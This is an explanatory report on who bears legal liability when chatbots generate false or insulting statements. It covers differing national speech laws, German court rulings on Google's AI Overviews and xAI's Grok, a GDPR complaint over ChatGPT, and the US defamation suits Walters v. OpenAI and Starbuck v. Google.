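# Who is liable for what a chatbot says when national speech laws conflict

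## Why can the same chatbot answer be lawful in one country and unlawful in another?

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learned to write by processing enormous amounts of text. Each company offers much the same model in many countries, but speech laws are still national. Every country protects reputations in some form, many punish disrespect towards a president or a flag, and many forbid attacks on ethnic or religious groups, but they set different limits and require different proof. The same sentence may be lawful in Chicago but lead to a claim for damages in London and a prosecution in Ankara.

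The mismatch is older than AI. A newspaper mostly served one country, and its editors knew the rules there. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) describes how such local gatekeepers used to enforce their own communities' norms on insults, hate speech and misinformation, and how information now bypasses them through search engines, social networks and chatbots. He calls this the bypass effect, and he finds the attempt to apply uniform speech norms to a global public "somewhat quixotic". Abiri groups chatbots with social networks, but the comparison is less useful for liability because a social network mostly displays what its users wrote, while a chatbot composes its own answers.

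### How a chatbot produces an answer

Long before anyone asks a chatbot a question, its developer, the company that trains the model, gathers a very large body of text. In pre-training, the model learns the patterns of that text without specific guidance. In fine-tuning, people supply labelled examples that steer it towards useful replies. The result is a set of weights, billions of numbers that together determine which words the model is likely to produce after any given input. A claim about a particular businessman, true or false, has no separate entry among the weights that an engineer could look up and delete.

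The operator is the company that offers the chatbot to the public, and it is often also the developer. When a user types a question, the operator's software adds other text around it before sending it to the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. System messages come from OpenAI. Further instructions may come from a deployer, a business that builds another company's model into its own service, such as a shop with a customer-service bot. (OpenAI calls such a customer a "developer", which elsewhere usually means the company that trains the model.) The user's question and any material that other programs return, such as the text of a web page, come next. People in the industry call the standing instructions at the top the system prompt.

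OpenAI's instructions override the deployer's, and the deployer's override the user's. Retrieved text has no authority to instruct the model, but it can still be the source of facts or errors in the answer. Users typically see only their own messages and the replies, and a deployer may not know that OpenAI has inserted a system message. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new edition that reorganises the guidance around five values.

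Web retrieval affects where a falsehood comes from. When a chatbot searches the web, the software fetches pages and the model uses parts of them in its reply. The search does not retrain the model, as Abiri explains. A false sentence about someone may therefore come from the model's weights, from a page that was itself wrong, or from the model combining two accurate pages about different people with the same name.

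The model then writes the reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. This is what OpenAI means when it defines the assistant's messages as "sampled from the language model". Suppose that in a sentence about a trial, the model gives "acquitted" a probability of 0.6 and "convicted" 0.3. If the software draws in those proportions, about three readers in ten get the damaging version, "convicted", and the others may never learn it exists. Someone who hears about that sentence and asks the chatbot the same question may not get the same answer.

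Many operators also run a filter, a separate program that checks the question or the draft reply and can withhold it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the product more generally as the model plus monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers around it. Normally no person reads the reply before the user sees it. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) suggests why. It applies an error rate of about 10 per cent for Google's AI search summaries to more than five trillion searches a year, which gives 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The true figure must be lower, because not every search produces a summary, but even 160 a second would be too many for any staff of editors to handle. Most such errors are harmless. Some concern people, and OpenAI's 2025 specification lists "inaccurate and potentially damaging information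 about a person" as a risk alongside wrong doses of medicine.

### Defamation, insult and hate speech

Defamation is a statement, usually a false one of fact, that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or company. *Defamation ABC*, a guide from the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, defines it as a false statement of fact that damages reputation, which excludes opinions, however harsh. This definition describes what ARTICLE 19 considers a good defamation law, and many actual laws are broader. Defamation laws go by names such as libel, slander, insult or *desacato*, and some countries put them in the civil code, others in the criminal code.

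The clearest difference is who bears the burden of proof. English law presumes that a damaging statement is false, so the defendant has to prove that it is true. In the US, the person suing has to prove that it is false, according to Purdue Global Law School. If the records are lost and neither side can prove anything, the defendant can lose in London and win in New York over the same sentence. US public officials and public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court set this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. Many European countries, unlike England, also place the burden of proof on the person suing, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Comparing US Libel with Other Nations*.

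Countries also classify defamation differently. In England it is a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person claims damages, and in France it is a crime. Groppo (2015), in *Commonalities in the English Tort and French Criminal Wrong of Defamation*, traces this difference to the separate histories of the two systems and argues that they still share an approach to the wrong itself. The classification still matters to a company, because a conviction has different consequences from an order to pay damages.

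Insult law punishes disrespect towards a person, an office, a religion or a national symbol, whether or not it involves a false statement. Turkey has a special offence of insulting the president, which Article 299 of its criminal code punishes with one to four years in prison, increased by one sixth if the insult is public. The Constitutional Court of Turkey's *Press Release Concerning the Decision on Insult Against the President* (2017) gives those terms and reports that the court refused to annul the article.

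Turkish prosecutors enforce the law against insulting the president, including against foreigners. Human Rights Watch (2025), which wants Turkey to scrap the offence, describes the case of Esila Ayık, a student who was detained for 40 days after she held up a banner calling President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan a dictator. In August 2026 the British economist Timothy Ash came under criminal investigation after he spoke of an age of "maybe sociopathic leaders" and then named Erdoğan and the Israeli prime minister, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish prosecutors investigate British economist over remarks linking Erdoğan to ‘sociopathic leaders’* (2026).

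Germany once protected foreign presidents in a similar way. Section 103 of its criminal code, quoted in the Library of Congress' *Lèse-Majesté in Germany* (2017), allowed up to three years in prison for insulting a foreign head of state. Few people had heard of it until March 2016, when the satirist Jan Böhmermann read an obscene poem about Erdoğan on German television and Erdoğan pressed charges. The German parliament then voted to abolish the section from 1 January 2018 (DW, 2017). The German Federal Government reasoned in *Cabinet overturns "lèse majesté section" of Criminal Code* that protecting representatives of foreign states requires no heavier penalty than protecting anyone else.

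The ordinary offence of insult in Section 185 remains, and it covers everybody. In the translation in The Left Berlin's *Inciting Hatred and Slinging Insults*, the maximum is one year in prison, or two if the insult is public, and a court can impose a fine instead. German law can therefore still punish someone for calling a foreign president a crude name, but the minimum penalty is a fine, whereas in Turkey it is a year in prison. Germany's criminal code also still allows heavier sentences for insulting politicians, though Koedel (2026), in *Justizminister wollen Paragraf zur Politikerbeleidigung einschränken*, reports that justice ministers want to keep this for local politicians only.

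Hate speech attacks people because of a characteristic they share, such as race, ethnicity or religion. It usually targets a group, so defamation law, which requires an identifiable victim, often does not cover it. But the categories overlap. According to *Treatment of Hate Speech in German Constitutional Law Part II*, German law can treat abuse of a single person as an insult under Section 185, and the defamation provisions apply when the abuse is public and includes factual claims that damage the victim's honour.

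Germany makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust in public, while the US Constitution protects a person who says the same thing. The disagreement is partly about what abuse of a group leads to. According to Revolutions in Communication, European hate speech laws presume that damage to a group's reputation is a precursor to violence. American courts require a much closer link, generally that the speaker intends to provoke immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed.

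### Speakers, hosts and blocking orders

A court can do little with a rule against a statement until it knows whom to hold responsible. The law has long distinguished a speaker, whose own words are at issue, from a host, which stores or displays the words of others. Schneier and Sanders start from an older version of this distinction. A telephone company carries whatever its customers say and is not liable for it, while a newspaper chooses both its own words and the quotations it prints, and is liable for both.

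Internet services did not fit neatly into existing law, so legislators wrote special rules for them. A safe harbour is a rule that frees an online service from liability for other people's content. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which Schneier and Sanders quote, forbids courts to treat a service as the speaker or publisher of content that someone else supplied. In defamation cases, this holds even if the service knows about the content and leaves it up. In the European Union, a host that learns of illegal content must act promptly or lose its protection. Social networks came to look more like editors when they stopped showing posts in order of time and began to select them by algorithm, and experts have argued ever since about whether Section 230 gives them too much protection.

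A generated statement, meaning a sentence that an AI model composes, also complicates the divide because no other person typed it. Schneier and Sanders argue that a search summary rewrites its sources and so exercises editorial discretion, and that a company that would be liable for a human writer's errors should be liable for the program's. The summary would then count as the company's own content, which a safe harbour for other people's content does not cover. The argument is strongest where the model introduced the error. It is weaker where the model faithfully repeated a false web page, or where the user dictated an insult and asked the chatbot to polish it.

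States can also issue blocking orders, which don't depend on finding a speaker. A blocking order requires a service or internet access providers to make a website, an account or a single item unreachable from a country, though people elsewhere can still read it. Turkey has used both prosecution and blocking against an editor who lives abroad. Nazlım (2026), in *Trial of Mehmet Murat Yıldırım for "insulting the president" adjourned*, reports that he did not attend the first hearing of his case in Ankara in September 2026 and that the court adjourned it until January 2027. The block on his personal X account required neither his presence nor a verdict. A chatbot has no such account to single out, since the offending sentence may exist only in one private conversation.

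### An invented answer

Suppose a US company offers its chatbot worldwide. Someone in Vienna asks it, in German, about a Turkish businessman who lives in Munich. The chatbot falsely replies that a court convicted him of bribery, then calls the president of Turkey a crude name.

Several parties could count as the speaker. The company trained the model and runs the service, but none of its staff chose these words or saw them. The user asked the question and may have asked for rudeness. A web page may already have carried the bribery story, in which case the story's author could also count. If the user had reached the chatbot through another firm's website, that firm, the deployer, would be another candidate.

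A country's law might forbid one part of the reply and allow the other. The bribery claim is a statement of fact that a court file can show to be wrong, but the crude name is neither true nor false, so truth can't be a defence for using it.

These few lines are connected to four states. The company is in the United States, the reader is in Austria, the businessman is in Germany, and both the businessman and the president are Turkish nationals. A connection alone does not give a court power over an American company, and a court that has such power may still be unable to order a change for readers in other countries.

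Once someone complains, the company can retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt, or filter replies that contain the businessman's name. Because chance affects which words the model produces, the company will find it hard to guarantee that the sentence never returns. It also has to decide whether to apply a change everywhere or in one country. OpenAI's 2025 specification allowed for adaptation "due to local laws" and promised openness about significant cases. Removing the false claim that the businessman was convicted makes the chatbot more accurate for every reader. But fact-checking cannot settle whether a president should be protected from crude names, and Turkey and Germany have answered that question differently.

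## When do European courts treat a chatbot's false statement as the company's own?

When a model invents a damaging claim, the injured person has no human author to sue, so a court must decide whether the claim counts as the company's own statement. Four German regional courts considered that question between September 2025 and June 2026. Three of the cases concerned AI Overviews, the AI summaries that Google generates from fetched web pages and shows above the search links. The Munich Regional Court I gave the fullest reasons in its judgment of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26).

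### Two publishers and a subscription trap

The claimants were a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026 someone searched for the publisher's name together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview opened with "yes" and followed this with the claim that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It linked both claimants to companies that run "subscription traps", in which customers sign up for something without realising they will have to pay. A search six days later produced a similar text, with the added claim that the publisher billed people after phone calls that never took place.

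Both overviews cited a law firm's article warning readers about a different business. The article did not mention the publishers, and no other linked page connected them with that business. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the court's theory of liability much more unusual.

The publishers' lawyers complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, so they resubmitted the complaint there. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, but the publishers still wanted a court order.

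### Why the court attributed the text to Google

German law lets people demand an end to an attack on their reputation without proving fault, and companies have a similar right. The courts distinguish a direct interferer, whose own conduct caused the harm, from an indirect one, who contributed to harm done by someone else. A search engine that only makes other people's pages findable is at most an indirect interferer. It becomes a direct one if it adopts the content as its own, which a court judges from the point of view of a reasonable average user. Google argued that it had only displayed information from third parties.

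The Munich court disagreed, partly because the overviews answered the question in new wording and with a structure that none of the linked pages had: a summary, a list of the features of the supposed scam, and advice on what to do. Google had also introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court therefore held that Google must accept the results as its own.

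The court gave most weight to the claims that appeared in no source. No linked page connected the publishers with the subscription-trap business or accused them of frequently changing names. The court noted that if Google had displayed only search results, the law firm's article would hardly have appeared as evidence against two publishers it never mentioned.

An invented claim is the easiest kind to attribute to the company, but the court also attributed to Google some allegations that may have come from customer reviews, such as the one that the publisher ignored letters. It held that Google had made these its own because the overview put them into sentences that the reviews did not contain. On that reasoning, a company can be responsible for paraphrasing somebody else's false accusation, even if the model added nothing to it.

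Google relied on two rulings of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court decided that a search engine need not check pages before listing them and has to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation. It reasoned that people could not use the internet without search engines, and that an operator normally has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists. The Munich court found that neither reason applied to an AI overview, because links alone make online information manageable and Google can compare its own summary with the source pages without contacting anyone. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

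In the 2013 autocomplete ruling, the Federal Court held Google responsible in principle for the search terms it suggests, but normally only once Google knows that a suggestion may infringe someone's rights. The Munich court pointed out that a suggested search term is only part of a question, while the overview formulated an answer.

Google also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared the overview with a newspaper's front page. German courts have long held publishers liable for a self-contained headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview made sense on its own and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

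The last argument was that the publishers had no case against the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the invented claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to remove a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. The court thought this would leave an unacceptable gap in the protection of reputation. It held Google liable as a direct interferer and denied it both the EU's safe harbour for hosts and the German notice-and-takedown rule for search engines.

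The court did not decide whether Google is liable from the moment a false overview appears. In paragraph 45 it wrote that a duty to check a particular statement might arise only after someone has pointed out that it may be unlawful. It left the question open because the publishers had undisputedly complained, by email and through the form. It did, however, reject limiting the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this may matter more to search companies than the attribution itself, since it affects how thoroughly they have to investigate complaints. A company that has received no complaint can still argue that it had no duty to check, although the Munich court's refusal to treat Google like a search engine makes the argument harder.

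### Sorting fact from opinion

The court then examined each contested statement. Nobody has to tolerate a false and damaging statement of fact. Opinions have more protection, but a court may still forbid one that rests on false facts.

The court treated the claimed link to the subscription-trap companies as a statement of fact. A sworn statement denied any such link, and Google gave no substantive response. The court also treated as factual the claims that the publishers demanded money from customers who had already paid, failed to unlock digital content and could not be reached by phone. It borrowed a rule from criminal defamation law and required Google to prove that these damaging claims were true. On the burden of proof, Germany is closer to England than to the European countries where the person suing must prove a claim false. Google produced negative reviews from rating portals, but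 the court found that complaints by unknown customers did not prove what they alleged.

The sentence about dubious business practices mixed fact and judgement. The court classified it as an opinion but still forbade it, because it rested mainly on the false link. The accusation of luring people into subscription traps was also an opinion, and the court rejected it because it had no factual basis. The customers in the reviews had complained about poor service, not about unknowingly taking out subscriptions.

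The court also weighed Google's interest in free expression, accepting in paragraph 63 that a foreign company can in principle rely on the German constitution's protection of opinion. It gave this interest less weight because an opinion produced by an algorithm is not anyone's conviction, and because offering AI search is mainly a business activity. The ruling does not exclude free-speech protection for generated text in Germany.

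Free expression helped Google with one of the two claims that the publishers lost. The publishers wanted the court to forbid the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but neither overview contained it. Readers might have drawn that conclusion, but the court refused to hold Google liable for an opinion that readers infer themselves. The publishers also objected to the statement that they worked with a particular debt-collection company. Working with debt collectors is not shameful enough to shift the burden of proof, so the publishers had to show that the statement was false, and they did not address it in their sworn declaration.

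The order forbids Google to repeat the remaining claims, and the court did not limit it to Germany. For each future breach, the court can fine Google up to 250,000 euros or order its managers detained for up to six months. Google paid no damages for the original overviews, but it must pay 80 per cent of the court costs.

Google argued that no order was necessary because the overviews no longer appeared. The court answered that the algorithms might produce the same claims again and that Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. The randomness of the model's output therefore counted against the company.

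According to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal. The company says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", not how overviews work in general. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that Google did not explain in its statement how to distinguish the two. No appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* lists the injunction as in force. The court reached its interim judgment on sworn statements and documents, without a full trial. Appeals in interim proceedings end at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice could reconsider its own search and autocomplete rulings only if someone brings a full action.

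### Hamburg, Frankfurt and Berlin

Eight months before the Munich judgment, the Hamburg Regional Court held another company, xAI, responsible for a statement generated by its chatbot Grok (LG Hamburg, 2025, order of 23 September 2025, case 324 O 461/25). Grok replies publicly to people on the social network X from its own account. In August 2025 it gave a user a list of five German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. One association on the list went to court and denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. xAI had the opportunity to respond but submitted nothing on the point, so the court treated Grok's claim as false.

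The Hamburg court discussed the AI in only three short paragraphs. It reasoned that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok's posts described them as based on facts, and it did not believe that users discount a statement because a machine wrote it. The court found that xAI, which ran the account, had at the very least made the statements its own by presenting them there. The threatened penalty was the same as in Munich.

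This reasoning fits a public account that the company controls, where a generated post looks much like any other corporate announcement. It less clearly covers a conversation that only one person can see. xAI also did not raise any defence that would have forced the court to explain its decision.

Two weeks earlier, on 10 September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court had ruled on an overview about penis enlargement (case 2-06 O 271/25). According to one sentence in the overview, surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body and move it to the outside. They actually cut only the ligaments that hold it in place. A group of doctors, worried about losing patients, sued under competition law, which bars a dominant company from unreasonably obstructing other businesses. The court accepted that a false overview could amount to such obstruction. It refused the injunction because the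 same overview later described the operation correctly, so someone who read the whole text would not be misled.

Accounts of the ruling differ on whether Google was responsible for the text. The heise article *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the judges left open whether the overview was Google's own statement or a collection of information from third parties. The trade publication PPC Land quotes the judges calling the overview a self-generated "conglomerate" and expressing "doubts" about Google's claim that it could not influence the output. These remarks favour treating the overview as Google's own statement, but heise's reading is safer because the doctors lost for a different reason and the court did not have to decide the point.

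The Frankfurt and Munich decisions are compatible on the importance of context. Correct information can put a misleading sentence right if it appears inside the overview, where a user is likely to read both, but not if it is on a linked page, which many users will never open.

The Berlin Regional Court II (LG Berlin II, 2026, case 52 O 62/26 eV) ruled for Google on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume distributor had claimed trade mark infringement and unfair competition over overviews and answers in AI Mode, a Google feature that lets users ask an AI questions and follow-up questions. Users who asked for "scent twins" of a famous perfume received a list of cheaper imitations with links to the sellers.

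EU trade mark law applies only if a company uses the mark itself, meaning that it controls the use and that the mark is part of its own commercial communication. The Berlin court found that neither condition was met. In its view, a normally informed user recognises an overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. Google does not steer the answer's content, which depends on what third parties have published. The court saw no need for a disclaimer. The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine does not compete with a perfume distributor, and because Google was not paid for the links in the answers.

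Lawyers disagree about whether the Munich and Berlin rulings can both be right. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that they can, because the Berlin answers mostly stayed within what the search results contained, while the Munich overviews added accusations and advice. Grünecker sees "markedly different views" in the two rulings and prefers Berlin's, which it considers closer to how AI search works in practice and to the older distinction between publishers and intermediaries. It fears that companies will suppress too much if every generated answer counts as theirs.

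The rulings differ partly because the Berlin court applied trade mark law and the Munich court applied reputation law. Google might be the source of a false accusation even if it is not advertising perfume. But the courts also disagreed about how an ordinary user understands an overview, and the difference in law does not explain that. On this point the Munich court is more persuasive, at least for invented claims, because an answer can't depend entirely on what third parties have published if no third party has published it. The Berlin ruling also offers little help to a company that leaves a false accusation online after the victim has objected, because the perfume distributor expressly told the court that it was not accusing Google of failing to act after a complaint.

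Much of the Munich reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a chatbot, because a chatbot also composes its own answer and often shows no links that might suggest it is passing on other people's words. The court also relied on Google's ability to compare the overview with its source pages. This applies less well to a chatbot, because if a false sentence comes from the model's weights, there may be no page to compare, and the company would have to investigate the facts as a newspaper does. The court noted that the overviews carried no warning that they could be wrong, whereas chatbots often do. The court's comparison with newspaper headlines suggests that a general notice would not excuse a specific false accusation, but it did not have to decide this.

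All four rulings come from German courts of first instance. These courts do not have to follow one another's rulings, and courts in the Netherlands, Austria or Ireland do not have to follow them either.

### Data protection and the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Private individuals can also rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway applies too. The Munich publishers could not, because they are companies. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and people can ask them to correct false data and in some circumstances to erase it. Complainants do not have to show damage to their reputation, so a wrong date of birth can be enough.

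The best-known complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. Euronews (2025) reports that it replied that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third. He had done none of this, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, which made the story more believable to anyone who knew him slightly.

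noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025. It accuses OpenAI of breaching the accuracy rule in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. TechCrunch quotes noyb's lawyer Joakim Söderberg, who rejects the idea that "a tiny disclaimer" could make up for false information, and gives the maximum fine as 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

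The evidence is thinner than in Munich, where the publishers had copies of the overviews and a later search produced a similar text. The Decoder tried to reproduce the murder story with ChatGPT and four other chatbots and failed. noyb maintains that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was switched off. It also says the answer appeared in other accounts, but has not shared proof of this. Without the full conversation, outsiders cannot rule out that earlier messages influenced the reply. The accusation would still be false, but such influence could affect how much of the blame falls on OpenAI.

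ChatGPT has since stopped telling the story, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's new web search, according to heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. The old association may still be in the model's weights, which a web search does not change. In an earlier noyb case from 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. The most important legal question in the Holmen complaint is whether blocking satisfies the accuracy rule, and no authority has answered it there.

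Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had taken over as the lead authority by the end of June 2025, although noyb had directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company. noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending in about November 2026, 20 months after the filing. The Munich publishers, by contrast, got their injunction about four months after the first false overview.

Another complaint against OpenAI, from the Netherlands, ended without a ruling on accuracy. According to DPC (2026), OpenAI supplied the personal data the complainant had asked for and said it had found no trace of the person's email address in its training data. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The complainant did not reply when the DPC wrote to ask whether this was satisfactory, and the DPC treated the matter as settled.

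Regulators elsewhere have investigated chatbots, but with little lasting effect. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* describes a wave of investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, including one in Poland after a security researcher complained that it had invented details of his life. Italy's authority went furthest and imposed a fine of 15 million euros for several breaches of the GDPR, but the Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026.

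A civil court therefore looks more promising than a regulator for the businessman in Munich whom a chatbot falsely describes as a convicted briber. But he might not get the same injunction as the publishers. The Munich court observed that the GDPR in principle takes precedence over national law, and it turned to German reputation law only after finding that the GDPR does not protect companies. OpenAI or Google could argue that a private person must rely on the GDPR instead, and the Munich judgment leaves that argument open.

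## What must a person defamed by a chatbot prove in the United States and other common-law countries?

The Munich publishers won their injunction without proving that anyone at Google had been careless, but US defamation law requires proof of fault. Although the details vary by state, a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant made a false and defamatory statement about them, communicated it to somebody else, was at fault and caused harm. Judges developed these requirements for people who write and print things, and each is harder to apply to a machine.

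The statement must assert a fact, and AI companies argue that sensible users don't read generated text as asserting facts. It must also be about the claimant. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, mentioned in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), the plaintiff complained that an AI had merged two unrelated documents about people with similar names.

Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than the claimant. A newspaper publisher knows how many copies it sold, but a chatbot may make the accusation to one user and not to the next. Claimants who have only asked the chatbot about themselves have evidence of what it tends to say, but they must still show that somebody else received the accusation.

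Private individuals usually have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, while public figures have to prove actual malice. Whether they must also prove harm depends on the state. Delaware presumes harm from certain kinds of grave accusation, but Tennessee requires evidence of it.

### Whose knowledge counts inside a company

Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, whether or not the defendant acted out of spite. The US Supreme Court defines recklessness here as having serious doubts about the truth. The claimant must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than in most civil claims.

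To apply the actual malice test, a court must examine a person's state of mind. The law professor Eugene Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that the relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) wrote that the claimant must ultimately show that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice.

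At a newspaper, those people are the reporter and the editor. With a chatbot, normally nobody at the company sees the sentence before the user does. The engineers who trained the model know that it makes mistakes, but not that it will falsely accuse a particular person. Once that person complains, someone at the company knows about the accusation, but whoever receives the complaint may have no control over the model.

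Direct proof of what someone knew is rare, so courts also accept circumstantial evidence. Adams lists several kinds, including a fabricated story, a motive for harming the claimant and a refusal to acknowledge a known error. Fabrication is strong evidence against a human writer, who knows the story is invented, but much weaker evidence against an AI company, whose model can invent a story without any employee knowing. Adams nevertheless counted in Starbuck's favour the claim that Google's AI had made up its sources, though neither side had argued the point.

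### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several unsuccessful attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

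The judge, Tracie Cason, refused in January 2024 to dismiss the case and gave no reasons. After the two sides exchanged evidence in discovery, she granted summary judgment to OpenAI on 19 May 2025, meaning she found no factual dispute that needed a trial. The media-law blog Inforrm identifies three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient on its own.

Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew ChatGPT's limitations, had seen several warnings during his research, and concluded that the accusation was false before acting on it.

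Walters also failed to prove fault under either the negligence standard or the actual malice standard that applied to him as a public figure. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could invent things. But the court, in a passage Adams quotes, found no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false. If general knowledge of a model's errors were enough, a developer would act with actual malice every time its chatbot got something wrong about a public figure.

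The last ground was that Walters could not show any loss for which he could recover damages. The accusation had reached one reader, who didn't believe it.

Inforrm considers the outcome a fairly straightforward application of established principles, which seems right on these facts. But the ruling doesn't give chatbots general immunity, because two of the three grounds depended on Riehl's scepticism. If a more trusting reader had cancelled a contract with Walters, OpenAI would have lost much of its case on meaning and damages. The ruling on fault didn't depend on what the reader believed, so it is more useful to other developers, though less so to a company that has already received a complaint.

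### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker from Tennessee, says he complained repeatedly after discovering in December 2023 that Google's chatbot, Bard, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. That month Google combined Bard with its newer AI tool, Gemini.

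Starbuck sued over 22 statements that he dates between 14 August and 17 October 2025, not over the earlier Bard statements. He alleges that Google's AI tools gave users statements that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he had shot a man in the leg. Four of the 22 placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says all of this was invented, and Google has not argued that any of it was true. Google's legal department had received written complaints from him on 31 July and 12 August, before the first of the 22 statements.

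On 24 July 2026, Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and lets the case continue if the claimant could possibly win. Federal courts require somewhat more. Google also accepted, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Google defamed Starbuck, or even that a chatbot's answer can be defamatory in Delaware.

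The dispute over publication was partly about a figure that Starbuck attributes to Google's AI. He says the AI reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users. Google objected that he was relying on the AI's output while claiming that it habitually produces falsehoods. Adams replied that she could not rule the figure out, because the AI might track its users and might have counted them correctly.

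The number is weak evidence. A language model composes a figure in the same way as any other text, and it cannot count other people's conversations unless the operator connects it to usage records. Google's logs, if produced in discovery, could show whether the number is right. Starbuck also says that his children and colleagues received false statements, and that two people approached him after reading them. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that Starbuck's side would eventually have to name those two people and question them under oath.

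Starbuck's evidence of actual malice also includes output in which, he says, the AI described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike politically. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before discovery. This evidence has the same weakness as the user count, since a chatbot can make up details about its own design as easily as it can make up a crime.

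The complaints to Google's legal department are more promising, although Adams did not know what they contained. She thought they might have identified the same false claims and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, who then did nothing. Google argued that its lawyers were not those people. Adams left the question for discovery, partly because a team runs such a tool.

Even if the letters reached the right people, they may not support all 22 claims equally. If Google learned from a letter that Starbuck had not been at the Capitol riot, and the chatbot then repeated that he had, Google could hardly say it had no reason to doubt the statement. But if no letter mentioned a shooting, it is harder to see who at Google knew that the shooting story was false. Starbuck would have to argue that Google was reckless to ignore a long series of fabrications about one man.

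Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams found that it did not control the case. The Georgia court had ruled after discovery, with expert evidence on ChatGPT that Walters never rebutted, while Adams had only a complaint to consider. Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the accusation. Starbuck also alleged that Google had advance notice and deliberately engineered the AI to defame him, which Walters had not argued about OpenAI.

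Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Starbuck had not identified any damage to his reputation. Adams found that emotional distress is sufficient harm under Tennessee law. Starbuck had described death threats and his fear that someone would attack his family over crimes he never committed.

There appears to have been no further ruling in the case by early December 2026. Starbuck had brought a similar suit against Meta in April 2025. The two sides settled that August, so there was no judgment for other claimants to rely on. Starbuck then advised Meta on bias in AI.

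### Does a warning protect the company?

American companies use the warning that a chatbot can make mistakes to dispute both meaning and fault. They argue that a reader who has seen the warning won't take the answer as fact, and that a company that warns its users is not reckless about the truth. In *Walters*, Cason gave both arguments some support, but she had evidence of the warnings that Riehl saw. In *Starbuck*, Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers because she could not tell what they said or who had seen them.

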